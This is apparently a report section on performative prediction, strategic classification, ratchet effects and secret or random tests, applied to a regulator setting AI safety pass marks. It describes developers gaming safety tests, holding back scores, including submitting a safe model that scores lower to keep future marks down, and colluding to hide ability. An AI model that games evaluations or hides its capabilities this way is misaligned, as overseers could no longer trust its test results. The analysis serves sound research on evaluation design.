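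A regulator that cannot measure inflation sees a score of 60 against a mark of 60 and finds nothing to correct, so the mark stays at 60 and real safety at 52.5. If it detects half of the inflation, perhaps because half of all incidents go unreported, the marks settle at 66 and real safety at 54. The regulator's records then look consistent, because it detects six points of inflation and has allowed for six. The marks can therefore converge without the regulator reaching its goal.

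### When firms give up or refuse to game

The firm in this illustration always passes, whatever the cost. Suppose instead that approval is worth 20 million dollars to it. The firm passes in the first round for 12.5 million, but passing at a mark of 67.5 would cost 38.3 million, so it doesn't try. The regulator then finds no inflation and returns the mark to 60. The mark alternates between 60 and 67.5 indefinitely, and the firm's model is off the market every other round. A constant mark of 62.5 would keep the firm in the market and produce about three points of improvement every round, but this method of revision never settles on that mark.

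A similar cycle can arise when a regulator judges many firms. In the earlier example, each firm would game by up to ten points, so 70 was the right mark to secure real safety of 60. If a fifth of the firms refuse to game, every gaming firm with a safe enough model still scores 70 or more under that mark. The only models scoring between 60 and 70 come from firms that refused to game, and all of them are safe enough. A regulator who refits the mark to these results will lower it to 60.

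Firms with real safety as low as 50 then game the test to score exactly 60, and the regulator raises the pass mark slightly to exclude them. The firms raise their scores to match, and the regulator keeps raising the mark until another rise would cause more errors on the latest results than going back to 60. It then returns the mark to 60. If the firms' safety levels are evenly spread, this drop comes when the mark is a little above 64, and the climb starts again.

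Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove a general version of this result for decisions based on a single score. A stable point exists if everybody games perfectly or if nobody games. If some people game and the rest never adapt, whatever the split, there is no stable point, and repeated refitting swings between the naive mark and a higher one. In their simulation, the swings were large even when almost everyone gamed.

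The process is more stable when firms respond less precisely. If they aim for the mark but misjudge it by varying amounts, a small change in the mark produces only a small change in the overall results. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a stable point then exists, at least in the limited sense that no small revision would look better. They argue that real responses are often imprecise in this way. For instance, restaurants gain customers when Yelp rounds their rating up by half a star, but researchers found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding thresholds.

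New York's high school exit exams are a counterexample. Scores jumped at the cutoffs while teachers could adjust their own pupils' marks, and the jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The teachers knew the cutoff and fully controlled the result. An AI developer that can privately run a published test as often as it likes before submitting a model is more like the teachers than like the restaurants. A regulator should therefore expect sharper responses from AI developers than from most of the groups in these examples.

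Refitting to all past data, instead of only the latest round, can stop the swings. In the accident example, a forecaster who starts at 0 and always publishes the average of past outcomes would forecast 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half (if people treat a forecast of exactly one half as low). Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use a version of this example to introduce a broader result about any "no-regret" method of revision, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single rule chosen with hindsight. If the decision-maker picks at random among all the rules such a method has produced, the mixture is stable, meaning that no fixed rule would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture generates. The proof needs no assumption about how people react, so the result holds even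 when a small change in the rule causes a sudden change in behavior.

A long memory has drawbacks for a regulator, though. In the illustration where the firm always passes, a regulator that averaged all past inflation would have reached a mark of 77 after twelve revisions, compared with 89 for one that used only the latest round. With approval worth 20 million dollars, averaging would make the mark settle near 62.6, the point where the firm is about to give up. The firm would then pass in only about 28 per cent of rounds, compared with half under the alternating marks. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee also requires the regulator to draw its rule at random, which would be hard to reconcile with a legal duty to apply a fixed and repeatable test.

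### When the past carries over

In the basic model, people respond only to the current rule. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response depend on the previous round's data as well. Revision is then guaranteed to settle only if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now also covers the influence of the past. If β and γ are equal, the limit on ε falls from 1 to 1/2.

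They show with a simple example that this stricter limit is necessary. Each new data value is 1 plus ε times the sum of the last data value and the current rule, and the decision-maker sets the next rule equal to the latest data value. Each revision is then 2ε times as large as the one before. At ε = 0.4, the revisions shrink by a fifth every round. At ε = 0.6, they grow by a fifth every round and never settle, although they would settle if new data didn't depend on past data.

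Whether memory helps a regulator depends on what carries over from one model to the next. In the pass-mark illustration, suppose the firm keeps its real safety gains but has to redo all its gaming because the regulator writes new questions. Suppose also that the first points of further improvement are cheap again each time. The pass marks then run 60, 67.5, 71.25, 71.25, 68.4 and 64.2 before returning to 60. Real safety reaches 60 in the third round and ends at about 64. The firm spends about 88 million dollars in total and then has no further costs, whereas it would eventually spend nearly 200 million on every model if its safety gains did not carry over. If gaming techniques carry over instead, the regulator loses this advantage.

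Brown and colleagues also considered groups that learn about a new rule late. They divided a simulated population of borrowers into three groups, one responding to the current rule, one to the previous rule and one to the rule before that. The lender could refit every round or wait three rounds for everyone to catch up. Waiting needed fewer revisions but took more rounds overall. The quickest group had an advantage either way. Over the first ten rounds, at a moderate strength of gaming, it received 2 to 2.4 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest. A small AI laboratory that hears about new tests late could be at a similar disadvantage each time a regulator revises them.

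### Stable rules with poor results

Even if revision settles, it may settle on a bad rule. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of every performative optimum, where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. When people hardly react, ε is close to zero, so the stable point is nearly optimal.

The bound can be too loose to be useful when reactions are stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case where the only stable point is the worst rule available. With β and γ both equal to 1, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and the data respond to the rule so that z = 0.75θ. The best-fitting rule for any given z is θ = z, so each revision multiplies θ by 0.75 and the rule shrinks towards zero. But after the data have responded, a rule's loss is −0.25θ². Lower loss is better, and the loss is 0 at the stable point,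 θ = 0, compared with −25 at θ = 10.

The decision-maker cannot detect the mistake from its own data, because when the rule is zero the data are also zero, and zero fits them best. Miller and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions repeated and take that as confirmation. In their example this happens whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, within the range where repeated revision is guaranteed to converge.

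The pass-mark illustration has a similar weakness once costs are included. Suppose each point of real safety is worth 20 million dollars to the public. At the stable mark of 90, the ten points gained are worth 200 million, which is what the firm spends to pass. A mark of 70 would gain only five points, worth 100 million, but the firm would spend just 50 million. The regulator never considers stopping at 70, because it revises the mark based only on inflation.

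Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how people respond, then using that estimate to choose the rule. For a regulator, this would mean trying several marks, recording how real safety and inflation change with each, and calculating the best mark. They prove that this calculation is manageable for some common kinds of response, even strong ones. But a regulator that has only ever used a mark of 60 has little basis for estimating what firms would do at 75.

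A regulator can also err by expecting too much gaming. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare perfect gaming with a broad class of other responses, in which nobody spends more than approval is worth and a lower pass mark never makes anyone worse off. A regulator who assumes perfect gaming sets the strictest mark that any response in this class would justify, which puts the heaviest burden on people who deserve to pass. If some developers are less calculating, that mark will be too high.

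### Applying the theory to a real regulator

Testing whether a rule is stable is straightforward in principle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest collecting data under the current rule, fitting the best rule to those data and checking whether it does better than the current one. The same data cannot show whether the rule is optimal, because they contain no information about how people would behave under a different one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives this as one reason researchers often aim for stability, even though the people who use a model usually want the optimum.

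Finding a stable rule can also be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once εβ/γ rises even slightly above 1, computing a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. No known method finds one efficiently in every case, though the problem is again much easier when the rule is a single pass mark.

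Developers may also answer to several regulators, each revising its own test. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work in which several decision-makers share one population, and their revisions settle under some conditions and become chaotic under others. A regulator's results could then change because another country had altered its rules.

An AI regulator also faces a shortage of data on real-world safety. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated risk minimisation practical only when large samples are easy to obtain, as they are in a simulation. They found no study that recorded how a population responds across a range of deployed rules, and most experiments in the field add an invented response to existing data. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify how sensitive a population is, or even that it responds in a fixed way. A regulator therefore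 can't look up ε for AI developers before deciding how often to change its test.

The theory also does not specify how long people take to respond. Drivers adjust to a new traffic forecast within hours, but borrowers may need years to work out a new lending rule, and the lender must wait longer still to see who defaults. A regulator that revises its test before developers have finished adapting will fit the new test to temporary behavior, but waiting leaves a flawed test in force. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that finding a good rule may take an impractically long time when people adapt slowly and real deployment is the only source of data, and they know of no solution.

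## Theory of speed and foresight: who adapts to whom

In most of the theory so far, developers respond to a new rule at once, and the regulator then looks at the results. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let both sides learn gradually, each at its own speed. They find that the slower side in effect moves first, because its choices stay in place long enough for the faster side to adapt to them.

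Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the operator retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, they do better with emails that will still attract clicks after the filter has adapted to them. Some Uber drivers have similarly planned around a pricing algorithm's response, by logging off together and returning once the apparent shortage had pushed up fares.

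The equilibrium depends on who leads. When the decision-maker leads, it is the rule with the lowest loss once agents have responded, which is called the performative optimum. When the agents lead, it is the behaviour that serves them best once the decision-maker has refitted its rule. Neither side has to calculate these equilibria in advance. Zrnic and colleagues assume only that the agents learn by a no-regret method. The benchmark for the agents' results is the best response to the rule if the rule stays fixed while they learn, but it takes the rule's reactions into account if the rule keeps reacting. Under some further conditions, a slow decision-maker ends up at the equilibrium where it leads, and a fast one ends up at the equilibrium where the agents lead.

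### Why both sides can prefer the agents to lead

Letting the agents lead can leave both sides better off. In one case that Zrnic and colleagues work out, a formula predicts quality by multiplying a measured feature by a weight. Suppose quality rises one for one with the feature before anyone games the formula, and people can inflate the feature by up to 2 units. The best weight after everyone has inflated by *m* is 1/(1 + m²), so more inflation makes the feature count for less.

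If the evaluator leads, any positive weight rewards inflation, so everyone inflates by the full 2 units. The best weight is then 0.2, and each person gains 0.4 on the predicted score. If the agents lead, they choose their inflation, *m*, knowing the weight will adjust. Their gain is m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1, where the weight and the gain are both 0.5. People inflate half as much and gain more, while the evaluator's loss from gaming falls from 0.4 to 0.25. However, the formula has no constant term, so the evaluator cannot subtract inflation that is the same for everyone.

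Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In their model, only unqualified agents can alter their features, again up to a limit. Neither side does worse when the agents lead, and in some cases both do better. In the simulations, the slower side updated 50,000 times, and the faster side updated 200 times between each of those updates. Both sides gained from having the agents lead when the limit was 2 units and 10 or 50 per cent of cases were qualified. The advantage disappeared in the long run when 90 per cent were qualified or the limit was 1 unit.

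The model treats the agents as a single decision-maker that chooses how much to game. Thousands of separate spammers would find it difficult to limit their gaming together, since each could game fully while the others held back. A few large AI developers might manage it more easily.

### A slow regulator and fast developers

Suppose a regulator revises its test every three years and developers release a new model every four months. There are nine releases between revisions, so the regulator leads and the developers follow, as in the original game of strategic classification. To benefit from leading, the regulator has to judge each possible rule by the behaviour it would cause, which can be hard to predict from past data.

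*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) constructs a case with two rules, A and B. Once agents have adapted to the rule in use, A misclassifies 20 per cent of cases and B misclassifies 25 per cent, so A is better. But on data from agents who have adapted to A, B would misclassify only 5 per cent. A regulator using A would therefore switch to B and see the error rate rise to 25 per cent. It would then stay with B, because A would appear to misclassify 90 per cent of cases in the new data.

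This regulator's situation only partly meets the conditions of Zrnic and colleagues' theorem. Their general result needs a very large number of fast updates for each slow one, and nine releases seem too few. However, a developer may get close to its best response within months by running private tests between releases. Zrnic and colleagues also show that a fixed number of fast updates is enough if agents improve steadily and continue from where they left off, as a developer would if it reused its test-preparation system.

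The regulator's own learning is a bigger obstacle. In the theorem, the regulator tries slightly different rules at random, observes its loss under each and adjusts. The theorem guarantees a limit on how far the regulator falls short of the best rule on average. This limit is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of revisions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. A regulator that had made four revisions in twelve years would need 64 to halve the limit, which would take 192 years at the same pace. It would also need to observe real-world safety after each revision. The theorem supports the idea that a slow regulator leads, but gives no reason to expect that it will find the best rule in a useful time.

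Zrnic and colleagues also assume that agents work at a fixed speed. If both sides could choose their speed and both wanted to lead, each might slow down to let the other adapt first, and they might never interact. AI developers that compete on new releases have strong reasons not to wait. But they may still have reason to look beyond the current test, because their results could affect the next one.

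### Holding back to keep the next mark low

Weitzman (1980) writes in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that almost all economic planning bases future targets partly on current performance. As Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a Soviet factory that met or beat its target received a higher one for the following years, which gave its manager less reason to raise current output. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Carmakers face the same incentive when current emissions readings set their future baselines.

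Suppose each point a developer scores now earns it $1 million but raises the next target by a point, which will cost $1.5 million to meet. If the developer values a dollar in the next round at 80 cents today, the future cost is worth $1.2 million now, so the developer holds back. If it values that dollar at 50 cents, the future cost is worth only $0.75 million now, so it scores the point. The gain and the future cost are equal at about 67 cents.

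Less frequent revision weakens this incentive. A developer that values a dollar next year at 80 cents today values a dollar in three years at about 51 cents, so a cost of 1.5 million three years away is worth about 0.77 million today and no longer deters it. But if the higher mark is permanent and costs 1.5 million in every later round, even the developer that values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents faces a total cost worth 1.5 million today, so it holds back too.

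A developer can hold back by doing less safety work or by making a safe model score lower on the test. In the one-round example, the firm that started at 64 left its score there. If the regulator based the next mark on the best scores, that firm might submit a version that scored exactly 60. Scores would then bunch at 60 whether firms had struggled to pass or had hidden what they could do.

In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) examine a planner who deals with a firm over two periods and cannot observe the firm's productivity. The planner pays a bonus per unit of output and adds or deducts a fixed sum. After seeing the first period's output, the planner sets new terms for the second.

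Suppose, using their quadratic cost formula, that the bonus is 1 per unit and a capable firm is twice as productive as a weak one. The capable firm's most profitable output is 2, which earns it a profit of 0.5. If it hides its ability by producing only 1, as a weak firm would, it earns 0.25, so hiding costs it 0.25 in the first period. In the second period it can earn 0.5 if the planner believes it is weak, but nothing if it has revealed its ability, because the planner then changes the fixed sum to take all its profit. So if capable firms value the second period more than half as much as the first, they hide their ability at least some of the time, and the planner can no longer rely on output to distinguish them from weak firms.

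A planner can raise the first-period bonus so that a firm loses more money by hiding its capability. Freixas and colleagues also show that the planner's best option may be to offer terms so harsh that only a capable firm produces anything, even if it would want both kinds of firm to produce if there were only one period. An AI regulator could similarly learn what is possible by starting with a target that only the strongest developers could meet, but the others would be off the market in the meantime.

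### Why a promise not to tighten is hard to believe

The ratchet effect would disappear if developers were sure that good results would not raise the next target. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner never does worse by binding itself in advance, because it could always commit to what it would have done anyway. But it is hard to make the commitment believable. They note that a planner is usually free to change its terms, that its successor may not feel obliged to honour them, and that new information may arrive. A complete commitment would have to specify a response to every possible piece of new information.

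Suppose an AI regulator promises to keep the mark at 60 for ten years, and a developer then easily reaches 80. The regulator now knows that a higher mark would prevent harm with little burden on the developer, so keeping its promise means accepting avoidable harm. A developer can foresee this and may hold back despite the promise. Keeping the promise could also be a mistake, since new kinds of dangerous requests will appear and developers will get better at gaming an old test.

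A more flexible commitment would be a schedule of rising marks, say 60, 65 and 70, that does not depend on anyone's results, so a high score in the first round would not change the second mark. The regulator would still be tempted to abandon the schedule if the first results showed that the marks were too easy.

People do not always hold back when their targets rise. *The Ratchet Effect* uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to test whether managers who do well find their next targets harder. Targets rose after good performance, but managers who had done well considered the new ones easier to meet, so the study rejects the ratchet effect. Perhaps targets rose by less than the managers' ability to meet them. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, so the results may not apply when developers doubt a regulator's promises.

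### Learning from firms that look ahead

A far-sighted firm can also mislead a regulator that is trying to learn how firms respond. A seller faces the same problem when trying to find out the most a regular customer will pay. A customer willing to pay 70 dollars might refuse to buy at 50, giving up a saving of 20 now in the hope that the seller will lower the price. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) show in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that a learner can discourage such deception by reacting more slowly.

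The agent receives a payoff between 0 and 1 in each round and values each round at γ times the one before. Payoffs *D* or more rounds away are therefore worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) in total today. If the learner waits *D* rounds before using any result, the agent will give up no more than that amount to mislead it. The agent's behaviour is then close to its short-sighted best response, and a method that tolerates small errors can learn from it.

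Patient agents require a long delay. To keep the sacrifice below 0.1, Haghtalab and colleagues' formula gives a delay of 6 rounds when γ is 0.5 and 20 rounds when γ is 0.8. With one round a year, the longer delay would last 20 years, which is far too long for a safety test. Shorter delays still help, because when γ is 0.8, each extra round of delay reduces an agent's maximum possible gain by a fifth.

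To create this delay, the regulator would have to save the most recent results for a later revision. Revising on a fixed date every three years is not enough by itself, because if the regulator uses every result up to that date, a developer that releases a model in the final month can influence the new mark almost immediately. The regulator could still apply the current mark to each new model straight away, since only revisions to the test need to wait.

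Slower reaction makes learning less efficient. For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues' guarantee worsens by a factor of roughly the fourth root of 1/(1 − γ), ignoring smaller terms. When γ is 0.8, the factor is about 1.5, on top of the already slow learning that Zrnic and colleagues describe. The guarantee also requires the learner to commit to its method in advance, and a regulator with new evidence that its test is too easy may not be able to resist acting on it. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that a third party could control the flow of information. A testing institute could do this by releasing results for use in revisions only after a set time.

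### A few large developers

A single borrower has almost no effect on a lender's next formula, so even a patient borrower has little reason to look ahead. One of five developers has much more influence. Suppose the next mark rises with the average score of all the firms, and the other numbers are as in the ratchet example, with the next round valued at 80 cents on the dollar. An extra point now costs a lone developer 1.2 million later. If the developer is one of five, the point raises the average by only a fifth of a point, so the later cost is 0.24 million and the developer chooses to earn the point.

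If all five do this, the mark rises by a full point and each pays 1.2 million for a gain of 1 million. Each would be 0.2 million better off if they all held back. An agreement to hold back would be fragile, because a developer that broke it while the others kept to it would gain 0.76 million. But five firms that watch one another's releases can detect a breach and respond to it, which thousands of borrowers cannot do.

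The outcome also depends on how the regulator sets the next mark. If it uses the best score, a developer gains nothing by holding back once a rival has shown what is possible. But if every rival is holding back, the first to score higher raises the mark for everyone and pays the full 1.2 million itself. The firms could therefore settle into either all hiding their ability or none doing so.

Competition for customers also discourages holding back. If a visible extra point brought in another 0.3 million in sales, its total value would be 1.3 million, and even a secure agreement to hold back would no longer pay. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran a labour-market experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it, whether market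 conditions favoured firms or workers. The parallel with AI is loose, because an AI developer cannot choose a different regulator for the same market, and safety that customers cannot see does not win sales.

A regulator may also make more believable promises when it deals with several long-lived firms. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) studies an employer with several long-term workers and finds that the links between these relationships can restore the employer's ability to commit and weaken the ratchet effect. The employer must weigh what it would gain by breaking past promises against the new information it still hopes to obtain. Similarly, an AI regulator that punished one developer for a good result could expect the others to stop revealing theirs.

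The theory is also harder to apply when there are only a few developers. In a large population individual mistakes tend to average out, but one large developer's change of strategy can alter the whole set of results. Developers can also copy one another's gaming methods, so they all adapt sooner. Many small firms could behave like one large firm if they all used the same test-preparation company. Haghtalab and colleagues give a comparable example of a tutoring school that prepares many students for the same exam and so has a lasting interest in how the exam changes.

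In all these models, firms influence the next rule only through their results. Large developers can also lobby for a lower target, a narrower test or a longer wait before the next revision. If lobbying costs less than holding down its scores, a developer may report excellent scores and argue that these make a stricter test unnecessary.

### Several regulators

Theorists study several regulators as multi-player performative prediction, in which the players are the rule-makers and their rules jointly affect the data each one sees. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of competing banks. If one bank tightens its lending rule, more applicants turn to the others, which may then need to revise their own rules.

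*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In a stable equilibrium, which extends the idea of a stable point, each rule is the best fit to the data that all the rules produce together. A Nash equilibrium also accounts for how the data would respond if one rule-maker changed its rule. Repeated refitting finds a stable equilibrium under fairly mild conditions, but efficient methods for finding a Nash equilibrium need stronger ones.

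Even a stable equilibrium becomes harder to guarantee as the number of regulators grows. For a single regulator, the ratio εβ/γ has to be below 1. For several, Zhang and colleagues require the squares of the regulators' ratios to add up to less than 1, so four identical regulators would each need a ratio below one half.

Suppose several regulators use the same test and choose how much weight to give it, from 0 to 1. More weight leads to more gaming, so each regulator's best weight is 1 minus 0.4 times the total weight that all of them used in the last round. With two regulators, the weights swing around 0.56 by smaller and smaller amounts until they settle there. With three, the swings grow until they all alternate between ignoring the test and relying on it completely. But if each regulator moves only halfway to its new best weight each round, the three settle quickly at about 0.45.

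*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that a related process can become chaotic. In its model, several predictors forecast the same outcome, and each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction. The predictors adjust gradually instead of refitting completely. If their adjustments are small enough relative to their combined influence, they settle at a point that is both stable and optimal. But for any fixed size of adjustment, enough combined influence can produce chaos, in which almost identical starting points lead to very different paths. Adding predictors can therefore cause chaos even if each one makes only small adjustments, and so can a single predictor with enough influence.

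Their proof covers one form of linear prediction, so it does not show that real regulators would behave chaotically. Farina and Perdomo also extend their guarantee for random mixtures of past rules to several rule-makers, if each revises its rules by a no-regret method. Regulators that cannot choose rules at random could instead make smaller revisions, or agree on a common test and revise it together, so that none is reacting to changes the others have caused.

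## Theory of secret and random tests

In most of the theory so far, developers know what the test contains before they respond to it. A regulator could instead use a *held-out test*, whose questions it keeps secret from developers, or draw the questions at random after the models are finished. Truong, Wang and colleagues work out in *Strategic Evaluation* when this would lead a developer to improve things the regulator cannot test.

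### The evaluation game

The game has a finite set of tasks, F, each weighted by how much it matters to society. A task might be refusing to help with fraud. The evaluator wants to maximize weighted average performance over all of F, but it knows of only some tasks and can test only some of those. The developer also knows of only some tasks, but these may include ones the evaluator has missed, because large developers build their own private tests.

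The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and score models. The developer then builds its model, the evaluator draws the tasks, and the developer's payoff is its score. Developers do not memorise questions in this game, so all work on a task produces real improvement. The danger, as Holmstrom and Milgrom described, is that work on measured tasks displaces all other work.

In an invented example, a developer has 100 days of safety work to divide among four equally important kinds of dangerous request: weapons, hacking, fraud and self-harm. Its score on each kind is ten times the square root of the days it spends on that kind. The evaluator can test only weapons and hacking.

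If the evaluator publishes those two tasks, the developer spends 50 days on each. It scores 71 on each and 0 on the other two, an average of 35. No reward based on the published tasks alone would make it spend a day on fraud. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed, published set that leaves something out, there are circumstances in which the model that is best for the developer is not the best one for society. This is a worst-case result, and the published test would do less damage if work on hacking also made the model better at refusing fraud.

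Suppose the evaluator announces that it will draw one task at random from a secret list. The developer does not know that the list has only two entries. If it thinks all four kinds of task are equally likely, it spends 25 days on each and scores 50 on each. Its score on the tested kinds falls from 71 to 50, but its average over all four rises from 35 to 50.

The result depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the true weights. B is the most that the choice of model can change performance on any one task, here 100 points. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the beliefs into the true weights. If the developer gives weapons and hacking a 30 per cent chance each and the others 20 per cent each, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most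 40 points. The actual loss is about one point, so the bound can be very loose.

If a developer found out that the list had two entries, it would go back to spending 50 days on each. A developer that had never thought of fraud would not work on it, whichever tests were drawn. Random tests therefore work best on a developer that knows a lot about the risks but little about the regulator.

The result can also fail when there is a pass mark, because the theorem assumes that the reward is the score itself, as on a leaderboard. If the developer needs 60 on whichever task the evaluator draws, an even split scores 50 on every kind and is certain to fail. Reaching 60 on one kind takes 36 days, so the developer does better to prepare two kinds, neglect the others and accept what it believes is a 50 per cent chance of passing. If the pass mark is 50, the even split always passes.

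### What developers learn from each round

In the repeated version, the evaluator draws *k* tasks each round and reveals them along with the score. The developer starts with correct beliefs about what matters, held as firmly as if it had already seen |F| tasks, where |F| is the number of tasks in the set. After *t* rounds it has seen *kt* real ones, which then make up a share kt/(kt + |F|) of the evidence behind its beliefs. The loss is at most:

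4B · kt/(kt + |F|)

If F contains 400 tasks and there are 20 rounds, drawing 20 tasks a round gives a bound of 2B, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed B. Drawing two tasks a round gives a bound of about 0.36B. The bound stops being informative once the developer has seen about 133 tasks, a third as many as F contains, which takes seven rounds at 20 tasks a round and 67 rounds at two.

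Drawing fewer tasks makes scores noisier. If a model's scores have variance σ² across tasks, the average of *k* tasks has a variance of about σ²/*k*, as long as *k* is small compared with the evaluator's list. If the standard deviation across tasks is 20 points, it is about 14 points for the average of two tasks and 4.5 for the average of 20. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model whose average over the full list is 65 would then miss a pass mark of 60 about 36 per cent of the time with two tasks and 13 per cent with 20.

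Writing fresh questions does not stop a developer from learning which subjects the evaluator tests. A new set of questions about weapons and hacking reveals those subjects as clearly as the old set did.

### Renewing the pool of tasks

As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep looking for gaps in its test's coverage. Each round it finds one gap, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks in and around that gap. User complaints could guide the search, because worse failures attract more complaints. Audits that check coverage by language or type of reasoning could also guide it.

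Renewal brings the test closer to what matters, so a developer that learns its contents does less harm by preparing for them. At ρ = 0.1, about 12 per cent of the original bias remains after 20 rounds, and imprecise corrections add some permanent error. Renewal also makes the developer's old observations outdated, so the developer never has the equivalent of more than k/ρ useful observations, however long the game lasts. With ρ = 0.1 and an evaluator that draws 20 tasks a round, that limit is 200.

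They then add the noise and the long-run loss from leakage into a single cost:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k)

The cost is lowest at *k* = σρ|F|/(√(ρ|F|) − σ), if ρ|F| is greater than σ². With 400 tasks, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 1, ρ|F| is 40 and the best *k* is 40/(6.32 − 1), or about 7.5.

| Tasks drawn per round | Noise | Leakage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.048 | 0.548 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.292 |
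| 20 | 0.050 | 0.333 | 0.383 |

An evaluator that renews its test faster can reveal more. At ρ = 0.4, the best *k* rises to about 14. The exact figures deserve little weight, though. If scores run from 0 to 1, their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and at that value the best *k* for ρ = 0.1 is only about 3.4. The formula also treats a unit of variance as being as bad as a unit of lost performance, but a regulator that must defend its decisions in court might care more about variance.

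Renewal is slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's set of AI evaluations, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues built a simulation from real results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. They used 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, which each question requires to different degrees. The simulated pool had 400 tasks. The evaluator knew of 90, which drew on only four of the skills. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight, so improving one skill left less capacity for the others.

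In a single round, publishing more tasks did not help the evaluator get past the limits of its four skills. With a secret random draw, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result. The secret draw's advantage over publishing shrank when the developer knew of fewer skills or had fewer samples.

The repeated game ran for 200 rounds. Without renewal, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With renewal at ρ = 0.1 and 0.2, the loss rose and then fell. The loss was largest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and renewed slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default. Leakage followed the predicted pattern, but its effect was small. The largest losses they plot are about 0.006, on a scale where the single-round results ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

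The formula for the best *k* was less successful. With σ² set to 2 and ρ = 0.01, it gave about 10 tasks a round, but three worked best in the simulation. At ρ = 0.1 it gave about 12, but 34 worked best, although a wide range of values did nearly as well. The formula correctly predicted that faster renewal allows more openness, but it underestimated how much more.

Only the pattern of skills in this simulation comes from real AI models. The researchers programmed the developer's beliefs, its fixed capacity and the evaluator's corrections. Real training may improve several skills at once, which would make published tests less harmful than the simulation suggests. The simulation also cannot show whether a company would broaden its safety work because of a secret test.

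### Random rewards

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) cite Bentham in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* and ask when his argument holds.

In one model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which one is easier for them. The employer cannot get both types of worker to do both tasks by openly announcing a formula that adds up the two results with fixed weights, or a menu of such formulas. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random which task will count for more. A worker who dislikes risk then does some of each as insurance.

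The strength of this effect depends on how much the worker dislikes risk. Suppose one task is 20 per cent harder for the worker than the other, and only the randomly chosen task earns any pay. Under the paper's formula, with pay of 1 per unit of work and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the worker puts about 2.5 times as much effort into the easier task. With a coefficient of 4, the ratio falls to about 1.25. If the worker knew that both tasks would earn the same rate, they would do only the easier one.

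Under a secret scheme, the employer must pay the worker more to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer cares less about balance between the tasks than the worker cares about their difference in difficulty. A small AI developer whose survival depends on one approval might respond to this kind of uncertainty much as the model predicts, but a large company with many products has less to fear from one unlucky test.

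### Random verdicts

A regulator could also make the decision itself partly random. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study this for gaming that doesn't change applicants' true qualifications. In one of their examples, half of the applicants are unqualified, and each unqualified applicant can pass as qualified at a cost of half the value of approval. Every rule without randomness is right only 50 per cent of the time, because it approves either everyone or no one.

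The regulator does better if it approves everyone who looks qualified and half of those who do not. Gaming then raises an applicant's chance of approval from 50 to 100 per cent, a gain that just equals the cost of gaming, so nobody does it. The regulator is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, or 75 per cent overall.

But once all applicants stop gaming the test, the regulator can identify everyone who is unqualified and has an incentive to reject them all. If applicants expect that, they go back to gaming. Braverman and Garg prove, under fairly general assumptions about costs, that a random rule that beats the best fixed rule is stable only if the regulator can commit to it. Ederer and colleagues' scheme depends less on commitment, since it has the same outcome when the employer chooses the odds at the same time as the worker chooses how to work.

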